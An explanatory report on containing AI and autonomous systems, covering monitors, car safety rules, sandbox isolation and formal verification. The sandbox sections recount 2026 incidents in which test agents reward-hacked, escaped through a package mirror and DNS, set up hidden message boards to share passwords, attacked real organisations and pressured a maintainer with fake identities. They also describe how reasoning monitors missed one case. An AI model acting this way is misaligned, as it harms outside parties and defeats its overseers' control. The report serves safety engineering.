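A monitor can calculate a cart's speed from its position readings, but it cannot calculate position from speed readings alone. If the position sensor reads 10 metres and then 12 a second later, the cart is moving at 2 m/s. But if the speed sensor reads 2 m/s and there is a wall at 100 metres, the cart could be at 10 metres, where it can safely continue, or at 99, where it cannot. A monitor with only speed readings therefore cannot enforce the position limit. Given the cart's starting position, it could add up the distance travelled, but it would then rely on that extra fact, and errors in the speed readings would accumulate.

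Wan and colleagues extend this reasoning to sensors that only partly distinguish two states. Let α be the risk that the gate permits an unsafe command, and let 1 − β be how often it must permit a useful one. Let δ measure how much the readings differ between the two states, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If the states require different decisions, then α + β + δ ≥ 1. For the cart with only a speed sensor, δ is 0, so a gate that lets the cart continue in 90% of safe cases has at least a 90% risk of letting it continue when it is about to hit the wall. A position sensor would reduce this risk, but more computing power or a cleverer AI would not.

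Controllability has a similar test. If a motor can change the cart's speed, the input column B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1). These columns are independent, so the rank is 2 and the motor can bring the cart to any position and speed. If the motor fails, B is (0, 0), the rank is 0, and the controller cannot keep the cart from the wall, even with perfect sensors. The test does not account for the motor's strength, but a real vehicle's safety depends heavily on how hard it can brake.

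### How far behind another car is safe?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which calculates how much room a car needs, given its brakes. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes an alternative to proving safety by driving. To show that a car causes at most one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and might have to start again after any change to its planning software. The paper instead aims for a car that never causes an accident, as long as other drivers behave within reasonable limits. It rejects a guarantee of no accidents at all, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop other cars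 from hitting it.

One of the model's rules is not to hit anyone from behind. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind speeds up throughout its response time, then brakes at the lowest rate that the model requires. The minimum safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is its minimum braking and B is the front car's maximum braking.

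Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s² and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The table compares the gap for a rear car that brakes at 4 m/s², as its designers assumed, with the gap for one that brakes at only 3 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet.

| Part of the formula | Rear braking 4 m/s² | Rear braking 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
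| Distance at the original speed during the response time | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Rear car's braking distance, from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m | 77.0 m |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Minimum safe gap | 43.2 m | 62.4 m |

If a car obeys the rule throughout and keeps the 43-metre gap but brakes at only 3 m/s², the gap is about 19 metres too short. In the worst case, the car hits the stationary car in front at almost 11 m/s, or about 39 km/h.

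Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car will not hit the one in front if it responds correctly whenever the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to check the model's safety for movement along the road. Both proofs assume braking figures that the car's real brakes did not match in the collision above. Neither proof contains a mistake that would explain the collision.

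Designers could choose more cautious figures, but these make the car harder to use. If designers assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the gap in this example would rise to 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such a rule would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the figures, with different values for wet roads, ice and snow. A developer can also declare the conditions in which a car may operate.

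### Uber's test car in Tempe

The safe-distance formula also assumes that the car has correctly recognised what is in front of it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 45 mph and detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her. She was then roughly 110 metres away, which left ample room to stop. The sensors kept registering that something was there, but the system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that it kept changing its classification of her and was not programmed to react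 to people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing.

Uber's self-driving system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian was about 24 metres away. Braking at 8 m/s², the car would have needed about 25 metres to stop, even with no delay. Hard braking might therefore not have prevented the collision, but it would have made it much less severe. However, the system was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact of an unavoidable crash. It relied on the human operator to intervene, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

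The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own system was driving. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman who was hit and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

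The car therefore had no independent control comparable to the backup in Simplex. Its last safeguard was a person, whose attention no software enforced.

### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

A fallback can also cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

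Cruise and General Motors commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. The report mainly examines what Cruise told officials about the dragging, while the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Fortune (2024) reports that the car classified the crash as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

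Pulling over after a minor side impact protects passengers and other drivers, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. But with a person under the taxi, the safe action was to stay still, and the taxi's estimate of its surroundings did not distinguish between the two situations. Verifying that it could steer smoothly to the kerb would not have revealed this problem, because the manoeuvre worked as designed. The designers also needed a reliable way to establish that the space under and around the car was clear before it moved, and a rule that kept it stationary when the sensors could not confirm this.

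## How does a sandbox confine an AI agent, and how have sandboxes failed?

The designers of a sandbox build the agent's surroundings themselves, so they can leave out any file, machine or website that the agent doesn't need. If the sandbox neither contains customer records nor connects to them, the agent can't alter them, and nobody has to predict its actions or write a rule for each one.

A sandbox works only if its boundary is in the right place and holds. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations. OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers around them. Anthropic's agents used internet connections that people had left open by mistake, while AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

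### From file permissions to an unplugged computer

Most isolation depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs have to call to read a file, start another program or use the network. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the kernel the agent's code can reach.

The weakest method uses the operating system's ordinary permissions. An administrator gives the agent its own user account, and the kernel blocks any request that the account's permissions don't allow. This stops the agent from reading other users' private files or changing system settings. The agent loses little usefulness, since it works on the real machine with the tools already there. But it can often see other running programs, and it can read any file left open to everyone. The protection depends on the whole kernel and every program with higher privileges working correctly, and on the administrator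 having set each permission correctly.

A container also runs on the machine's own kernel, but the kernel gives the programs inside it a separate view of the computer, with their own files, list of running programs and network connection. A program inside normally has no name for a file outside, so it can't try to open one. Containers start quickly and use little memory, so a company can run thousands at once, each with the software its task needs.

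The weakness of containers is the kernel they share. Linux offers programs more than 300 kinds of system call, and its source code runs to tens of millions of lines, although no single machine uses all of that code. Anderson had already considered a far smaller operating system too big to analyse completely. One mistake in the kernel code that a container can reach may give an agent control of the machine and every other container on it. Administrators also weaken containers, for example by giving one access to a folder on the host for convenience. In a benchmark from March 2026, language models could break out of containers that researchers had deliberately left vulnerable.

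A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that sits between the container and the real kernel. Google's gVisor, for example, handles most system calls itself and uses only a limited set of the real kernel's services. An agent that exploits a flaw in the user-space kernel controls one program with few privileges, and still needs a second flaw to take over the machine. However, programs that open many files or connections run more slowly on a user-space kernel, and some don't run at all because it lacks a feature they need.

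A virtual machine gives the agent a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical machine among several virtual machines, with help from the processor. An agent that takes complete control of its own kernel still controls only the simulated computer. The trusted base consists of the hypervisor, the simulated disks and network cards, and the processor. This is usually much less code than a full kernel, and researchers have proved a few very small systems of this kind correct. Ordinary virtual machines are slow to start, and each needs memory for a complete operating system. Micro virtual machines start faster and use less memory because they leave out most of the simulated devices.

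Virtual machines don't remove every channel between programs on the same hardware. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that let one program infer another's data from small differences in timing, a channel Lampson would have called covert.

The strongest method is to disconnect the computer from every network. The remaining risk comes mostly from the people who carry data in and out and from the devices they use. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, reached isolated computers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably on USB drives. Disconnection is also the least practical method, because the agent can't install packages or look anything up, and the model has to run inside the sandbox, on hardware that few organisations own. Most sandboxes for agents therefore keep at least one connection, between the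 agent's tools and the model that directs them.

### Network limits and credentials

A virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the computer it runs on, but not other computers on the internet. Administrators therefore need a separate limit on what the agent can contact. They can cut off the network, allow only listed destinations, or send every request through a proxy that inspects it. Cutting off the network prevents leaks over it and attacks on outsiders, but a coding agent that can't download packages or documentation can do much less.

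A common compromise is a mirror, an internal server that stores copies of public software packages. The agent connects to the mirror, and only the mirror connects to the internet. The company can then choose which packages to offer and log every request.

Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, can extend an agent's reach beyond its sandbox. An agent inside a virtual machine can still delete a cloud database if it can contact the cloud and has a token that permits the deletion. Designers can limit the damage by giving each agent its own token, restricting what the token permits and having it expire when the task ends. They can also keep the token outside the sandbox. The agent then sends its request without a token, and a proxy checks the request and adds the token, so the agent can't copy it or use it elsewhere.

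Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends a strict version of these limits for organisations that test its models' hacking skills. The sandbox should have no internet access by default. Its only outside connection should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox.

### Why every permitted service becomes part of the boundary

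Suppose a firewall blocks an agent's access to the internet but allows requests to a package mirror, which has internet access so that it can download packages it doesn't yet hold. If a flaw in the mirror's software lets the agent make it fetch something else, the agent can reach whatever the mirror can reach, even though the firewall is working as designed. The trusted base therefore has to include the mirror, every other service the agent can contact, and whatever those services can contact in turn.

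Such paths are easy to miss because each component looks safe when engineers examine it separately. The team checking the sandbox finds that it has no internet connection, and the team running the mirror finds that only internal users can contact it. Both teams are right about their own system, but the agent can use the two systems together.

A shared service also connects its users to one another. If two agents can both write files to a server and read each other's files, they have what Lampson called a storage channel, even if there is no network connection between their sandboxes. Administrators can make the service read-only or give each agent a separate copy, but these measures are somewhat less convenient and use more computing power.

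### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how both problems arose in the same system. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents went to Hugging Face to look for the answers, a form of cheating that researchers call reward hacking. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the activity. OpenAI had left off the safeguards that protect its products in order to measure the most the models could do.

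Each agent worked in a container without direct internet access. It installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory had its own internet connection, though the designers assumed it would only supply packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, it was the agents' main way out. Some workloads could also read web pages through a separate cache.

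By 26 May, agents in training runs were reaching the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. OpenAI repaired the service in early July, but on 8 July agents got out again through previously unknown flaws. On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine beneath its container tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's firewall blocked the attempt, but the agent then got out through Artifactory. A mirror with a fixed stock of packages and no outside connection would have been less convenient, but a flaw in it would not have given agents this route to the internet.

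OpenAI also assumed that agents in separate containers would work separately. But many workloads used the same Artifactory credential, which allowed them to save files that other agents could read. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own, using Artifactory as a message board. This required no software flaw, because the credential already permitted it.

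In early July, OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared credential and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. By 8 July, agents had created another board that didn't need the credential. They used it to share passwords and methods, divide up work and continue what others had started. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed there were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had tested the sandbox before the incident, but a test with one agent at a time would not show how well it withstands many agents that pool what they learn.

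Several people had noticed signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The volume of activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The leaders of the response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Testing resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents reached the internet again.

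OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes while it works and flag signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It made this estimate after studying the incident closely, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform in other kinds of incidents.

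Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers by exploiting flaws in its software and using passwords that its users had exposed on the public internet. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Keeping OpenAI's own credentials out of the sandbox would not have prevented this, because an agent with internet access can find credentials that other people have left exposed.

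Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own systems, and it connected the two events the next day. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the container environment and now requires risky or untrusted code to run in virtual machines. Two separate sets of network controls restrict that code, one at the sandbox and one across the wider cluster. Other controls prevent a compromised workload or service from loosening its own network limits.

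OpenAI wants the new design to keep an agent from reaching the internet or the company's other internal networks even if the agent takes over one workload or one supporting service. This requirement is more realistic than the old one, because engineers can't repair a flaw before anyone has found it. They can also test it by assuming that an agent controls a particular service and checking what it could reach from there. OpenAI still allows some high-risk workloads to use a service that provides cached internet content, so that service remains part of the boundary and needs the same test.

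OpenAI also extended its reasoning monitors to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When a serious alert arrives, staff must pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures have slowed the company's research. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September. An agent had used DNS, the service that looks up websites' network addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. Nearly every network provides DNS, and an administrator can easily overlook it when listing the ways out of a sandbox.

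### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, had left the connection open, so the models did not have to escape.

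Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, among records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
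| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

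Neither company knew that the environments were connected. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the runs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The two affected organisations it had contacted by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

The statement that the models had no internet access was false and did nothing to block access. It may have made their behaviour worse by giving them a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording doesn't block access either, but the instruction still applies if a fault in the sandbox leaves the internet reachable.

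In July, Anthropic saw these incidents more as an operational failure than as a failure of the models' alignment. It revised this view in September, after restarting the Mythos 5 run from several points with clearer evidence that the target was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

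The same investigation tested whether monitors would have caught the behaviour. Monitors that block actions during a run caught it reliably, but one that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. OpenAI's favourable estimate for its own reasoning monitors may therefore not apply when a model's reasoning has led it to a false belief.

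In August, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and to confirm that each task has a solution, since agents often look elsewhere when they can't complete a task as intended. A review of Anthropic's own sandboxes found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It found several configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

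Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports less serious behaviour on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects.

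*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This keeps agents off real websites during those tests, but the tests can no longer measure how agents behave on the live web. Some of the unintended actions also came from Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude, where employees often want an agent that can use the web.

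### AISI's deliberate connection

AISI gave its agents internet access to learn what a capable attacker could do with the same models. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

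In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real harm.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox. Each worked in a virtual machine that isolated it from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out. The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but had not expected them to use it to target people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reassess it soon enough as models improved.

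The open internet connection also undermined the separation between runs, even though AISI's agents were in separate virtual machines. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Artifactory had the same effect at OpenAI.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. Nobody had built a monitor to watch this evaluation as it ran. Some tasks had faulty instructions that led agents to believe no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

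AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was ready to resume most evaluation work by 1 October, after tightening internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and changing how it designs tests.

### Poor engineering or more capable agents?

Many of these failures look like ordinary security mistakes. OpenAI gave agents a shared credential and a package service with internet access, and its staff allowed a suspicious run to continue. Green also criticises the company for rebuilding Artifactory in July without repairing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Anthropic's models used basic techniques on a connection that nobody had checked, while AISI had given its agents access to the whole internet. Anderson and Lampson had identified the main weaknesses in OpenAI's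 design more than fifty years earlier, when Anderson required that a monitor check every reference and Lampson warned about storage channels. OpenAI writes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

But the agents also did things that well-run companies may not be ready for. At OpenAI, they found and combined previously unknown flaws, then returned to the internet a day after testing resumed. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A rare configuration error or obscure flaw is more dangerous when thousands of agents search persistently and some of them share what they find. Anthropic concludes that secure infrastructure will always be only one of several layers it needs.

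Poor engineering explains more of what went wrong in these incidents. Anthropic's environments had no working barrier for an agent to defeat, and AISI's barrier protected only its own systems. Even at OpenAI, the network controls blocked an agent that had taken over the machine beneath its container, and the way out was a service the designers had chosen to permit. These accounts therefore don't show whether agents can defeat strong isolation that has no indirect route outside, because the agents usually had an easier way out. Much of the evidence comes from organisations describing their own failures, although the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of how OpenAI's models behaved.

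Whether a sandbox is adequate also depends on the agent inside it. AISI's choice to allow internet access became riskier as the models improved, even though the sandbox stayed the same. If a task needs nothing from outside, designers can remove connections and add independent barriers. But an agent that has to send email, buy goods or contribute to public software needs some power to affect other people, and isolating its computer can't remove that power without also preventing the work. In AISI's most serious case, limiting which sites the agent could contact, or what it could post there, would have protected the GitHub maintainer, while a stronger virtual machine would not. Such limits would also have made the test less like a real attack.

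## What can be proved about the software around an AI?

The kernel, sandbox and monitor around an agent are ordinary programs, and a mistake in any of them can undo the limit it enforces. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives the example of Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a program gain privileges it should not have had. Researchers disclosed it in April 2026, after it had been in the kernel for nearly a decade. Unlike tests, which cover only the inputs that someone tries, a machine-checked proof covers every input that the mathematical model allows, including untested ones that a persistent agent might find.

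### Model, specification, invariant and checker

Suppose the shop's monitor uses two numbers to enforce the $500 daily limit on refunds. The total paid so far, t, starts at 0, and the remaining budget, r, starts at 500. When the agent requests a refund of x dollars and x is no greater than r, the monitor pays it, adds x to t and subtracts x from r. Otherwise it does nothing.

These rules are a model of the monitor, and the specification is that t never exceeds 500. The agent can make any number of requests, so nobody can check every possible sequence. A proof by induction instead shows that the specification holds at the start and that no single request can break it. Here the specification is too weak to prove the second step, because it allows a state in which t is 450 and r is 300, and from there the monitor would pay another $300.

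The monitor never reaches that state, but proving this requires a stronger statement, that t + r = 500 and r is not negative. The statement holds at the start, when t is 0 and r is 500. A payment moves x from r to t, which leaves the sum unchanged, and the comparison stops r from falling below zero. A refusal changes neither number. The statement therefore holds after every request, so t can't exceed 500. A statement that every step preserves is called an invariant, and much of the work of verifying a program is finding the right invariants.

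A proof checker is a program that confirms each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. Because it examines every step, it doesn't matter whether an expert, a student or a language model wrote the proof. The checker itself has to be correct, which is easier to establish if it is small.

A valid proof can still mislead if its model of the software is wrong. Suppose the real monitor stores amounts as 32-bit numbers, which go up to about 2.1 billion. A request for $3 billion would be stored as a negative number, so it would pass the comparison with r. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes whole numbers of unlimited size, which the shop's monitor doesn't use.

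### The seL4 kernel

A kernel proved correct would remove a large part of a sandbox's trusted base. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first formal proof of correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only the most basic jobs, such as separating programs' memory, passing messages between them and enforcing their access rights. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, far fewer than Linux.

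Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's C code always behaves as its specification describes, a property called functional correctness. It follows that the kernel never crashes and never performs an unsafe operation.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification gives the effect of each system call without explaining how the kernel achieves it. The second description adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code. Klein and colleagues showed that each description refines the one above it, meaning that the more detailed version can do only what the less detailed version permits. Researchers can then prove a property of the short abstract specification and know that the C code has it too. This works only for properties that can be expressed in the logic they used, which excludes some security properties.

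Around 80% of the properties Klein and colleagues proved concerned invariants. For example, the kernel might keep a list of programs waiting to run, with each entry linked to the next and previous ones. The invariant is that the forward and backward links agree. Klein and colleagues explain that such a proof has to cover the whole kernel, because any code that writes to memory could damage the list. Adding an entry also briefly breaks the invariant, so an interruption at that point could leave the list damaged. They made the proof easier by running the kernel with interrupts mostly disabled and supporting only one processor.

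The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware were correct. (A compiler translates source code into the processor's instructions.) Later work removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, adds a proof that the compiled kernel correctly implements the C code, and another that the kernel enforces its access rules, which is the property a sandbox needs most. The original project had proved that property only for a high-level model that was not yet connected to the code. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* reports that the proofs now cover several kinds of processor.

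*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. The proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 lines of C.

Compilers provide some evidence that correctness proofs reduce bugs. The seL4 project's website quotes a study that tested compilers with randomly generated programs. It found bugs in the middle stages of every compiler except CompCert, which has a correctness proof and was tested for about six years of processor time. The seL4 developers still test their kernel, partly because tests can reveal mistakes in code that the proof assumes is correct.

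### vWasm: confining any program

Verifying a sandbox is easier than verifying a kernel's complete behaviour, because a sandbox only has to keep code contained. vWasm is a compiler for WebAssembly, a format that browsers and other software use to run untrusted code. Such a compiler must ensure that the instructions it produces use only the memory set aside for them, and a bug can let the code escape. An article from USENIX, an association for computing researchers, describes several such bugs, including one that affected two WebAssembly systems, Lucet and Wasmtime.

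vWasm's developers limited the proof to the stage of the compiler that enforces the sandbox:

| Stage | Job | Does the guarantee depend on it? | Did they prove it correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | Translates WebAssembly into an intermediate form | No | No |
| Sandboxing pass | Confines memory access and jumps | Yes | Yes |
| Printer | Writes out the processor's instructions | Yes | No, but it is simple enough to audit |

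The theorem says that if code produced by vWasm's sandboxing pass starts in a valid state, with a sandbox of reasonable size, it will never perform an invalid operation, such as accessing memory outside the sandbox, however many steps it runs. This holds whatever the original program was meant to do, so the theorem covers programs written by attackers or by an AI. If vWasm can't compile a program safely, it can stop with an error.

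The theorem establishes only that the compiled program stays inside the sandbox, not that it gives the right answers. This guarantee holds even if the front end garbles the program completely. The narrow aim kept the proof to about 3,500 lines, and the whole compiler took about two person-years. The sandboxing pass changed running times by only 0.2%.

The same developers built another compiler, rWasm, in one person-month. It translates WebAssembly into a restricted form of the programming language Rust, which prevents programs from accessing memory that isn't theirs. The code it produces also runs faster. However, its sandbox depends on the Rust compiler, which engineers have tested extensively but not proved correct.

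Neither sandbox limits the harm that code can do through the functions it is allowed to call. OpenAI's agents got out through the package service because of the same weakness.

### Containment verification: a proof for any AI

Moon and Varshney apply this approach to an agent framework, the software that receives a model's requests and carries them out. They want to prove that the framework produces only permitted effects, whatever the AI requests. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represented the AI as a function with no content, so Dafny has to allow for every action the function could return. Since the proof uses no facts about how the AI chooses, it covers a helpful model, a deceptive one and one that picks actions at random.

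The AI can return only actions that belong to the action interface. For each one, the framework produces an event, which is either an effect on the outside world or, if it refuses the action, no effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state before the action, the action, the event and the state afterwards. The theorem has two premises:

- Abstract safety: in a simplified model of the framework, every step satisfies the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
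- Refinement: the framework and the simplified model start in matching states. For every step the framework can take, the model can take a matching step with the same action and a matching event. If the model's step satisfies the policy, so does the framework's.

It follows that the framework satisfies the policy at every step, with any AI. Every run of the framework starts in a state that matches a starting state in the model. Each time the AI chooses an action, the model can take a matching step, which leaves the framework and the model in matching states again. The model therefore has a run with the same actions the AI chose. That run is safe by the first premise, so the framework's run is safe by the second.

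To apply this result to a real agent, engineers must also assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the interface and appears in the model as an event. Moon and Varshney call this assumption "effect exclusivity". It resembles Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked. The theorem does not prove the assumption, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox.

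### The file-reading agent

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. One of their agents reads files through an interface with four kinds of action. The agent may read only files under its workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take a limited number of steps.

Suppose that the workspace is /project, the only permitted tool is called "search" and the limit is 20 steps. At the start, the agent has read nothing, called no tools and taken no steps, so all three rules hold. The proof then has to show that no request can break them:

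| The AI's request | Event | Why the rules still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Read /project/notes.txt | The framework reads the file | The path is under the workspace |
| Read /home/passwords.txt | No effect | The list of files read has not changed |
| Call "search" | The framework calls the tool | The tool is on the allowlist |
| Call "send email" | No effect | The list of tools called has not changed |
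| Any action once the limit is reached | No effect | The number of steps stays at 20 |

Dafny checks this for every path and every tool name, not just these examples. However, the rules are quite weak. The first only requires the path to begin with the workspace's own path. If the workspace contains a link to a file elsewhere, a permitted path can lead outside, and the guarantee then depends on how other software handles links. The second only covers which tool the agent calls, so the agent could put the contents of a private file into a search query without breaking the rule.

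Language models wrote the specification, the simplified model and the proof. A language model that could see the framework's code while writing the safety rules might simply describe what the code does, and the proof would then succeed whether or not the code is safe. Moon and Varshney prevented this by hiding the code from the language model while it wrote the rules. Before the final proof, they also checked that the files were well formed, that a version with most of the proof's content removed failed, and that a version with a deliberate mistake failed.

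They made four runs, using the file-reading agent and another that retrieves documents, and compared results with and without access to the code. Every part passed the three checks. Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's program. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the pieces of text that language models process.

Dafny then translated the verified framework into Python, the language it runs in. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events. These tests are useful because no proof covers the translation, and the mathematical model leaves out timing, hardware faults and what happens when several operations run at once.

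### A safety rule that checked nothing

Moon and Varshney list three ways in which an agent with a verified framework could still cause harm:

- The proof of refinement fails. Dafny reports this, so developers can find out before they use the framework.
- An effect reaches the outside world without passing through the interface.
- The policy leaves out something its authors wanted.

Dafny can't detect the last two, and the document-retrieving agent provided an example of a missing rule. This agent was supposed to read only documents on a list, but the template for the safety rules had no place for documents, only a list of tool calls and an allowlist of tools. When the language model couldn't see the code, it treated reading a document as a tool call. The rule "every tool call is on the allowlist" then meant that every document the agent read was on the list, as required.

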